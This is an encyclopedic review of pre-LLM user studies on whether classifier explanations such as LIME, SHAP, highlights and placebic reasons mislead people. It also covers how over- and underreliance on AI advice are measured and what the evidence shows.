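# Misleading explanations in explainable machine learning user studies before large language models

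## What makes an explanation misleading, and how is its effect measured?

Explainable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. The most accurate models, such as large neural networks, are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to answer, so researchers have developed methods that attach an explanation to each output. They hoped that a doctor or a judge who saw the reasons behind a recommendation would follow good recommendations and catch bad ones. This has often not happened in user studies, which are experiments where people make decisions with a model's help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) concluded from earlier experiments that explanations had either left people's acceptance of wrong recommendations unchanged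 or increased it, unless the design made people think the problem through, though their own experiments found exceptions.

In most of these studies, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) recommends an answer, such as flu or no flu, or likely or unlikely to reoffend. A person sees the case and the recommendation and makes the decision. Some participants also see an explanation. The researchers know the correct answers and make sure that some recommendations are wrong, because only those can show whether the explanation made people more wary. Specialists seldom take part. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent studies of reliance on AI, and 20 of them relied on lay people or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated system instead of a working model, which lets researchers choose the errors.

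"Before large language models" here refers more to a kind of explanation than to a date. In the older line of work, the system made a prediction and a separate method (or the researchers) supplied the reasons, whereas a language model writes its own justification in prose. A 2023 experiment in which a classifier's recommendation comes with highlighted evidence therefore belongs to the older line, even though chatbots were already widely used.

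### Post-hoc explanations and models that people can read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one widely used method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In their example, a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To produce this list, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, each with some entries removed at random, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few entries to the classifier's outputs, giving most influence to the copies that resemble the original record. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and the sum only has to match the classifier's behaviour on records similar to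 this patient's.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of flu at 20% when it has no information about the patient, 50% when it has only the sneezing, 30% when it has only the headache, and 80% when it has both. If the sneezing comes first, it adds 30 points and the headache adds another 30. If the headache comes first, it adds 10 and the sneezing adds 50. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the sneezing gets 40 points and the headache 20, which add up to the 60-point rise from 20% to 80%. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the averages from a sample.

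Designers often show such scores in colour, marking the words or image regions with the largest weights. A highlight explanation is any explanation that marks the supposedly decisive parts of the input, whatever method produced it.

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules. It predicts that a released defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A judge can read the whole model in a few seconds and see what it leaves out. On data from one Florida county, it performed about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, used in American courts, that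 takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin concludes that post-hoc explanation is often a poor substitute for building a readable model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that researchers must also test whether a model is readable by design, and some components of language-processing models that were thought to be readable have since been called into doubt.

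### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A post-hoc explanation can be good or bad in at least three respects. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a model itself, gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether the explanation names what the model actually used internally. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The literature uses these terms loosely. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues check what they call local faithfulness by comparing outputs, which makes it a kind of fidelity.

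An invented example shows that the same explanation can rate differently on fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose a model uses only age and predicts rearrest for anyone under 25. One explanation is that it predicts rearrest for people who have worked for less than three years. If nearly all the under-25s fit that description and few older people do, the explanation will match the model's output almost every time, and many readers will find it sensible. Its fidelity and plausibility are high, but it is unfaithful because the model has no information about work. Another explanation is that the model predicts rearrest for people under 20. This sounds equally sensible and is faithful about the feature, but its fidelity is poor because the wrong cut-off makes it fail to match the model's output for everyone from 20 to 24, who may be a large part of the caseload.

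An explanation can also be correct but look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen, and LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to use it. The explanation was useful despite being implausible, because it showed that the classifier would not be as accurate outside this dataset.

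Researchers worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate component, trained on reasons that people wrote, generates a textual explanation. This training rewards text that sounds right, and nothing in it ties the text to how the model works. They imagine a judge who believes such an explanation gives the real basis for a risk score, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

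An explanation with high fidelity to the model can still mislead. Rudin notes that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. A more serious problem arises when two features are correlated. A formula based on one feature will then reproduce the outputs of a model based on the other, and comparing their outputs will not reveal that they use different features.

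User studies cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that marks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with these explanations, because marked punctuation would make them doubt the prediction, even though none of the explanations is faithful. So better decisions show that an explanation was useful, but neither better nor worse decisions show whether it was faithful.

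### Four cases under one name

An explanation is misleading when it leads a person to trust a model or prediction that does not merit trust, or to distrust one that does. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) formally tests this by comparing the reader's verdict on the model with the correct one. Because the definition depends on the effect on the reader, a misleading explanation need not contain a false statement or have a dishonest author. The definition therefore covers four situations that papers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

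An explanation can be an honest account of a wrong prediction. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a simulated system recommended one of four exits from a maze, and a coloured line marked the route to it. When the recommendation was wrong, the line ran through a wall. The line truthfully showed how the system arrived at its mistake, and anyone who traced it could find the error. A person who accepted the wrong exit anyway had failed to check the route, or had decided that checking was not worth the effort, rather than believed a false explanation.

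An explanation may instead carry no information. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one presented as evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it contains a transverse flute. A heat map that would look the same whatever the answer cannot help anyone judge the answer, and if it raises confidence, it does so only because it looks like a reason. The verbal counterpart is a placebic explanation, a statement that has the form of a reason but tells the reader nothing about the decision.

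Explanations can also be false by accident. LIME's random copies are one source of error, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces several kinds of uncertainty in how LIME builds its explanations. Another source is correlation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and COMPAS may use only those two. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders have had to infer how it works from its scores, and such mistakes can arise and persist as a result.

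Misleading explanations can arise by chance, but a dishonest developer can also produce them on purpose. They can choose, from many explanations that match the model's outputs equally well, one that leaves out the embarrassing feature. They can also tamper with the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided on race alone, while the explanations from both methods gave harmless reasons. Fairwashing means presenting an acceptable explanation of a model that decides on unacceptable grounds.

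It matters which of these a study has tested, because they call for different remedies. A more careful reader will notice the line through the maze wall. But someone who has only a false explanation to go on can't tell that it is false, however carefully they read it, so the remedy has to be access to the model or an independent audit. The usual measures of reliance also record whether the recommendation was right but not whether the explanation was, so a false explanation of a right recommendation counts as harmless. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that accounts for the correctness of both the explanation and the prediction.

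### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person's decision follows the system's advice. A person may trust a system but overrule it because she feels sure of her own answer, or distrust it but follow it because she has nothing better to go on.

Following advice is a good thing when the advice is right, so reliance alone says little. Two ratios separate the good from the bad:

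$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{wrong recommendations given}}$$

$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{right recommendations given}}$$

An invented participant, A, makes 20 yes-or-no decisions with recommendations from a system that is right in 15 cases and wrong in five. She accepts 12 of the 15 right recommendations and three of the five wrong ones. Her overreliance is 3/5, or 60%, and her underreliance is 3/15, or 20%. She agrees with the system in 15 cases (75%) and reaches the correct answer in 14 (70%), by accepting 12 right recommendations and rejecting two wrong ones.

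Agreement and accuracy are the figures that come most readily to hand, and three further participants show what is wrong with them.

| Participant | Right advice accepted (of 15) | Wrong advice accepted (of 5) | Agreement | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 15 | 0 | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 14 | 5 | 95% | 70% | 100% | 7% |
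| D | 9 | 0 | 45% | 70% | 0% | 40% |

A and B agree with the system equally often, but B makes no mistakes. A, C and D are equally accurate, but C accepts all of the system's errors, while D rejects them all along with much of its correct advice. An explanation that made D behave like C would therefore not change accuracy.

Accuracy can rise even when people rely too much on the system. Had A accepted everything, she would have scored 75%, five points more than she did, with an overreliance of 100%. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in experiments where the system is much better than the people, an explanation may improve results by encouraging blind acceptance. The more demanding standard is complementary performance, in which person and system together are more accurate than either alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that some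 studies still report neither ratio, only whether people did better with the system than without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, all of which set out to measure appropriate reliance, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

Similar accuracy can hide a difference in overreliance among real participants too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, in most conditions with help from a simulated system. Some versions of the interface showed the system's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others made people wait for it, ask for it, or commit to an answer first. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 56% with the immediate versions and 57% with the others, but overreliance was 64% and 48%. A quarter of the scored questions came with a wrong suggestion. The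 published averages imply that people with the immediate versions did somewhat better on the remaining questions, at roughly 72% against 67%, which offset their greater overreliance. Average trust on the questionnaire was 3.91 and 3.72 on a five-point scale, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Overreliance also has two weaknesses as a measure. First, it depends on the number of possible answers. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, someone who guesses at random in a yes-or-no task will match half of the wrong recommendations, an overreliance of 50%. In their maze task, which has four exits, random guessing gives 25%. An overreliance of 60% is therefore much more worrying in the maze than in a yes-or-no task, and raw percentages from different experiments are hard to compare. Second, when there are more than two options, people can reject wrong advice and still answer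 incorrectly. In the meal experiment, participants did this in about a quarter of their answers to questions with wrong advice.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Under what influence*. Ratios of this sort ignore what the person would have answered unaided, so they measure agreement with bad advice rather than its influence. Suppose A had written down her own answers first. Of the five cases where the advice was wrong, she was already wrong in two and stayed wrong. In the other three she started out right, then kept her answer twice and switched to the wrong one once. Her overreliance is still 60% (three of five), although the system misled her only once.

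Schemmer and colleagues devised two measures that use the first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the advice when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer when the advice is wrong. A's relative self-reliance is two out of three. If she was wrong at first in five of the 15 cases with right advice, and switched in two of those five, her relative AI reliance is two out of five. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures but restricts them to cases of initial disagreement, because a person who agreed from the start shows no clear sign of reliance.

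These measures come closer to what researchers want to know, and most of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis ask participants for an answer before showing them the recommendation. But *To Trust or to Think* includes this step among its methods for making people think harder, so a study that uses it may find less overreliance than the same system would cause in a clinic or a courtroom, where nobody has to commit to an opinion first. A study can instead leave out the first answer and compare overreliance between people who saw the recommendation with its explanation and people who saw the recommendation alone. The percentages are then cruder, but with random assignment, lucky guesses and prior mistakes should inflate them about equally in both groups, so the difference between the groups estimates what the explanation added.

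## Does a reason raise trust even when it carries no information?

A placebic explanation gives people the impression that a system has reasons but, unlike a real explanation, gives them no information. If it raises trust as much as a real explanation does, a rise in trust is not evidence of understanding. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, states that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust a recommendation more, regardless of the explanation's quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues are less sure whether people trust explained systems because they understand them better or because they take any explanation as a signal to trust. The few experiments on this question are mostly small, and their results conflict.

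### Reasons between people

The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which studied 120 people about to use a library photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first, giving either no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

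| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Big | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

Langer and colleagues think that people follow a script for small favours, in which they agree if someone asks and gives a reason, without taking in what the reason is. When a favour takes more effort, people consider the reason, and an empty one is then no more effective than giving none.

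They found something similar with letters. They posted a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people picked at random from the telephone directory. Among the doctors, 55% returned it when the covering letter had a familiar form (a signed request or an unsigned demand), and 32% when the form was unfamiliar. The other recipients showed no such preference. The researchers attributed this, after the fact, to those recipients being used to different kinds of letter.

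The famous photocopier result rests on very few people. Each small-favour group had 15 or 16 members, and nine people agreed when given no reason, compared with 14 when given an empty one. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes four further studies that used the same kind of request. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick", a distinction people could make only by listening. Two more photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to replicate the original result.

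In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed a different kind of experiment, in which people became more confident that something was true after being asked to explain why it might be true or to imagine it happening. Koehler argues that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. While they do this, they see the problem and weigh the evidence in ways that favour the claim, and they search for information differently, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage.

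These people produced the explanations themselves, whereas someone who consults a classifier is given one. But Tešić and Hahn cite Koehler, among others, for the broader claim that providing an explanation for something raises confidence in it. Koehler also holds that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. A doctor who reads that sneezing and headache point to flu, and checks whether the rest of the record fits, is probably treating the flu diagnosis as true while checking.

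On Langer's account, people accept empty reasons because they aren't paying attention, so making them pay attention should prevent it. Koehler's participants, however, were already thinking hard about how the claim could be true, so more attention would not obviously help them. An explanation with some content would also give them more material for that thinking than an empty one would.

### Advice from expert systems

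Researchers first studied these questions in software using expert systems, programs that give advice by applying if-then rules to specialist knowledge. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could explain its advice. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was laid out as if-then rules and they believed it came from an expert system. The supposed source and the layout therefore affected people's opinions of advisers and problems, but people who hold these opinions may still reject bad advice.

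A year later, Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, examined whether people do reject incorrect advice. The study tested the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes examine a message's arguments and sometimes rely on cues such as who sent it. They are more likely to rely on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments. Of 71 participants who received incorrect advice, 36 agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less afterwards. Dijkstra concludes that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

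The recall scores are the strongest evidence here because they don't depend on participants' own judgments of their effort. But participants' behavior determined which group they were in, so the comparison cannot show that inattention caused the agreement. Agreement may instead have caused the inattention, since someone who agreed with the advice at first glance had little reason to keep reading it.

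If people do skip the reasons, it should matter little how a designer words them. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) tested wording directly in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system). They gave 116 business students 30 charts of share prices, each with a forecast for the next period and an explanation. The forecast gave a single figure and a range, and the students could change either. The explanations were about one line long for some students and four or five lines for others, and they used either words such as "definitely" or words such as "possibly".

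The explanations were made up. The researchers had generated the prices artificially and calculated the forecasts with a standard formula that extrapolates from past values. One explanation was that a new government subsidy had raised the price excessively, so it would drop. There was no subsidy, and the formula could not have taken one into account.

Neither length nor confident wording made much difference. In all four groups, the students changed 41% to 45% of the single figures and 51% to 57% of the ranges. Those who read long, confident explanations changed the width of the ranges least, by 14% on average, compared with 16% or 17% in the other groups. Even this small effect is less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because they treat 3,480 forecasts from 116 people as independent.

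People's opinions of an explanation predicted their behaviour much better. One class of 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was. They changed 27% of the single-figure forecasts whose explanations they called helpful, 41% where they saw no real value in the explanation and 55% where they called it misleading. Gönül and colleagues infer that explanations persuade people by seeming informative. It could also be that students who already agreed with a forecast were inclined to find its explanation helpful. On average, the class rated these invented reasons as somewhat helpful. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether having one raised acceptance. Gönül and colleagues report that an earlier forecasting study by Lawrence and others found that it did.

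### "Because the algorithm calculated it"

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to an app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilos and liked salad least. The mock-up app always recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read that the app used her age, weight and height to work out her calorie intake and nutritional values, and they also saw how certain the recommendation was.

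In a questionnaire afterwards, two of the ten participants who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight of those who got placebic explanations agreed that these made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

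Eiband and colleagues report only descriptive results because the groups were so small. The gap between two out of ten and nine out of ten is hard to attribute to chance, even considering that it is one of the widest in the questionnaire. The difference in salad choices is weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as none versus four would occur about 9% of the time if explanations had no effect on anyone's choice.

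The wording of the placebic explanations is a bigger problem. One of them stated that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm." This gives an empty reason, but it also promises the best result. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three who turned it down said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with the salad. The promise may therefore have influenced people more than the empty reason did.

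Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a cleaner placebo in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, a study of 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. The pupils solved five exercises on Wiski, a mathematics website that recommended three more after each one. Twelve pupils saw the placebo, which was just a statement that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Another 12 saw a real explanation, which said that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need and showed a chart of how many their peers had needed. The remaining 13 saw only that Wiski recommended the exercise.

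The questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust between the placebo group and the group without explanations, and the placebo group had the lowest median scores for how competent and how honest the site seemed. Real explanations raised a combined trust score compared with both the placebo and no explanation, although answers to the single question of whether pupils trusted the recommendations did not differ significantly. Some pupils noticed that the placebo explained nothing and complained that the site "just says calculated by the algorithm". Others were content with it, and one wrote that because the algorithm recommended the next exercise, they trusted the algorithm. Two pupils who had received no explanation seemed to believe that they had.

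However, the pupils who saw no explanations accepted fewer recommendations than the placebo group (p = 0.039) and the group with real explanations (p = 0.007). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, putting the placebo result above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a placebo effect on behaviour is therefore limited to the four salads in the other study and this borderline result from 25 schoolchildren. Neither study included recommendations known to be wrong, so neither can show overreliance.

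### Explanations that look wrong

People can object much more easily to a highlight explanation that marks the wrong thing than to a sentence such as "the algorithm calculated it", and wrong highlights tend to lower trust.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched a simulated classifier label 40 photographs as cats or dogs. It was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest. One group saw red boxes around features that people would use, such as the eyes, ears and snout. A second group saw boxes around the background or an indistinct patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and afterwards estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

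The students who saw the odd boxes underestimated the classifier on both measures, although they had watched it classify as many photographs correctly as the other students had. Students who saw sensible boxes gave no higher estimates than students who saw none. Some of the suspicion may have been reasonable, because a classifier that relies on the grass could fail on a dog indoors, much as the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers would fail on other text. But the new photographs were of the same kind as the old ones, so the lower estimates were wrong for them. Explanations can therefore mislead people into trusting a system too little, and an odd-looking explanation may do so even when it is faithful. Nourani and colleagues note that a real classifier could use exactly that patch of fur.

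Ooge and colleagues treat this as a placebo experiment whose result conflicts with the one from the nutrition app, but the two experiments are less alike than that suggests. A box around the grass gives the viewer information, because it shows that the classifier seems to be using the wrong part of the image. Nourani and colleagues also asked the students to rate every explanation, partly to make sure that they paid attention. By Langer's account, a bad reason should stop working when people pay attention.

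Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran a larger experiment with real classifiers. They recruited 327 people online, and 286 gave usable answers. Each person first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive, then sorted them again with a classifier's prediction beside each one. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The last was a copy of the best one, trained with all the labels swapped. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw colour highlighting on the four words that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw it on four words picked at random.

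To check the fidelity of these highlights, the researchers cut each tweet down to the four coloured words and ran the classifier again. It gave its original answer in at least 97% of cases with the influential words and in 72% to 77% with random words. The second figure is well above the 50% expected by chance, so even the random highlights carried some information.

Each participant then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows.

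| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most, and no kind of explanation raised stated trust in any row. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do and are put off when the highlighted words show otherwise. They also conclude that explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. That goes further than the evidence, because their bad classifier was very easy to spot. It was wrong about nearly every tweet, on a matter that the participants had just judged for themselves.

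### What people say and what they do

Papenmeier and colleagues also measured behaviour. Everyone sorted the tweets twice, so the researchers could count how often a person replaced a correct answer with the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 6% of possible cases without an explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with the influential words. The difference between 6% and 36% was statistically significant. People without explanations expressed the most trust but were the least likely to adopt the classifier's errors.

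This result is striking but not firm. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had at most one real chance to be misled. With about 32 people in each condition, the gap between 6% and 36% amounts to about ten people's answers to one tweet each. The pattern did not recur with the 76% classifier, where the figures were 11%, 13% and 12%. That classifier made three or four mistakes per set, so it allowed a better measurement. The researchers call the measure ambiguous and highly variable.

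Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, appear to have found the opposite. They played 80 people clips of old Eurovision Song Contest entries and asked whether each song had come first or last. The participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI, actually a simulation that was right half the time and often contradicted them. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written to justify each prediction using a randomly chosen line of the song's lyrics. These texts were false rather than empty, and a convincing falsehood may well have different effects from a placebo, but they too gave no information about how the prediction was made.

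Ten people without explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with seven people with explanations. Spillner and colleagues describe this as the group with explanations following the AI less, but the difference was not significant and is better described as no detectable effect. The group with explanations had also taken longer over their first answers and got more of them right (70% against 63%) before seeing anything from the AI, so they may have had better reason to keep those answers. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, perhaps partly because they had already committed to an answer.

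On the questionnaire, people given bogus explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 of the 80 answered it. None of those who commented on the explanations noticed that some mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery.

Stated trust and behaviour diverged in a different way in each of these experiments. Papenmeier's participants expressed less trust in the best classifier when it came with explanations but followed its errors more often. Spillner's expressed more trust but followed the advice no more often. The pupils on the mathematics website expressed about the same trust with a placebo as without one, but accepted more recommendations. Because questionnaires can overstate or understate reliance, researchers can't apply a single correction. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*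 (2026) lists other complaints about trust questionnaires, including that people misread the items, and measures reliance instead. A questionnaire can still show that people like an interface better or feel that they understand it. But people can feel informed when they have learned nothing, as did the eight who found the nutrition app's empty explanations enlightening.

Small samples limit these studies as much as their measures do. With two groups of ten, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. In Papenmeier's experiment, the largest effect of any explanation on stated trust was 0.4 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which groups of ten would miss more often than not. Spillner's groups of 40 could also reliably detect only a large difference. A quarter of the people without explanations switched at least once, and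 for an 80% chance of detection, the share in the other group would have had to fall to about 4% or rise to about 55%. So when these experiments find no difference, a sizeable one could still exist, and when a small experiment does find a difference, its estimate is probably too large. The participants were also mostly students, schoolchildren and online volunteers doing tasks with little at stake, and specialists at work may respond differently.

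On this evidence, an empty reason can make people say they trust a system more, at least when they have no cause to examine it. It is still uncertain whether it changes what they do. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group with placebic explanations as well as a group with none. This is worthwhile even if the placebo effect turns out to be small, because an experiment that compares only real explanations with none cannot separate the effect of an explanation's form from that of its content. The difference between the placebic group and the group with none shows the effect of form, and any further difference between real and placebic explanations shows the effect of content.

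## What happens when a classifier is wrong and explains itself?

Unlike a placebic explanation, a real one can give a careful reader grounds to reject a recommendation, such as irrelevant highlighted words or a flaw in the argument. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use explanations this way, in experiments much larger than the placebo studies. They designed the experiments to find out why earlier studies had reported that explanations improved accuracy. In their experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

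### When blind acceptance pays

In one of those earlier studies, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. Without help, participants were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A simple classifier based on the words in each review was right 87% of the time. Each version of the interface had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

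People who saw the classifier's verdict were right 61.9% of the time. When a heatmap also shaded the ten words with the most weight, the figure rose to 72.5%. This looks like a strong case for explanations, but people could have gained as much by simply agreeing more often. Suppose someone accepts a fixed share *t* of the verdicts without regard to their merit. She is right whenever she accepts a right verdict or rejects a wrong one, so her accuracy is

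$$0.87t + 0.13(1-t) = 0.13 + 0.74t$$

If *t* rises from 66% to 80%, her accuracy rises from 62% to 72%, which is almost exactly the improvement that Lai and Tan found.

Their participants came close to this. The heatmap group followed 78.7% of the verdicts. Together with the group's accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan stress that people followed right verdicts more often than wrong ones in all five versions that showed a verdict, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, neither of which had the real heatmap. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, interpret the same results as an indiscriminate rise in acceptance. The heatmap also improved accuracy only slightly when people saw it without a verdict, so the shaded words evidently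 did little to help them recognise a fake themselves.

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random. People who saw it followed 73.4% of the classifier's verdicts, significantly more than people who saw the verdicts alone. This is better evidence that an uninformative explanation can change behaviour than the small placebo studies involving salads and schoolchildren. Real heatmaps raised acceptance more than random ones, so their content also had some effect. Participants who were told, falsely, that the classifier was about 50% accurate also followed it more often than those told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% accuracy would have made it useless.

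### Matching the classifier to the people

Bansal and colleagues found the same imbalance between people and AI in other studies that had reported benefits from explanations, including these three.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutritional content | 46% | 75% | 74% |

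In each case, decisions would have been most accurate if the AI had made them alone. When deferring to the AI improves accuracy this much, a study can't show whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each could then correct some of the other's mistakes, and copying the AI was no longer the best strategy. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. The classifier labeled 42 of the 50 reviews in each set correctly (84%), while unaided people in a pilot study averaged 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task used 20 multiple-choice questions that required logical reasoning but no specialist knowledge, taken from a preparation book for the LSAT, the entrance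 test for American law schools. The AI answered 13 correctly (65%), compared with 67% for unaided people in the pilot.

The main study recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had about 100 participants in each condition. According to the paper, only 35% of the 508 LSAT recruits passed the screening questions. That would be too few to fill five groups of 100, so 508 may be the number who finished.

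One group in each task worked without help. Everyone else saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the recommendation was to be right. For the baseline group, that was all. The other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- One-sided explanations gave reasons for the recommended answer only.
- Two-sided explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice.
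- Adaptive explanations were one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

LIME chose which words to highlight in the reviews. Pilot participants had complained about the quality of the explanations, so another group saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers had chosen the phrases by hand.

Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, and they earned more for correct answers. In the review task, an extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the LSAT task, bonuses started at 30% and 50%, so copying the AI would have earned some of the extra money.

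### Gains and losses that cancel

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. People who saw its recommendations and confidence scores reached 89%, which is complementary performance. Those who also saw one-sided explanations reached 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On all three tasks, every group with help did better than both the AI and unaided people, and no kind of explanation, including the hand-picked phrases, improved significantly on the confidence score alone.

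This null result is informative, unlike those from the small placebo studies. Each group had about 100 people, with little variation between them, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of more than about one percentage point on the beer reviews.

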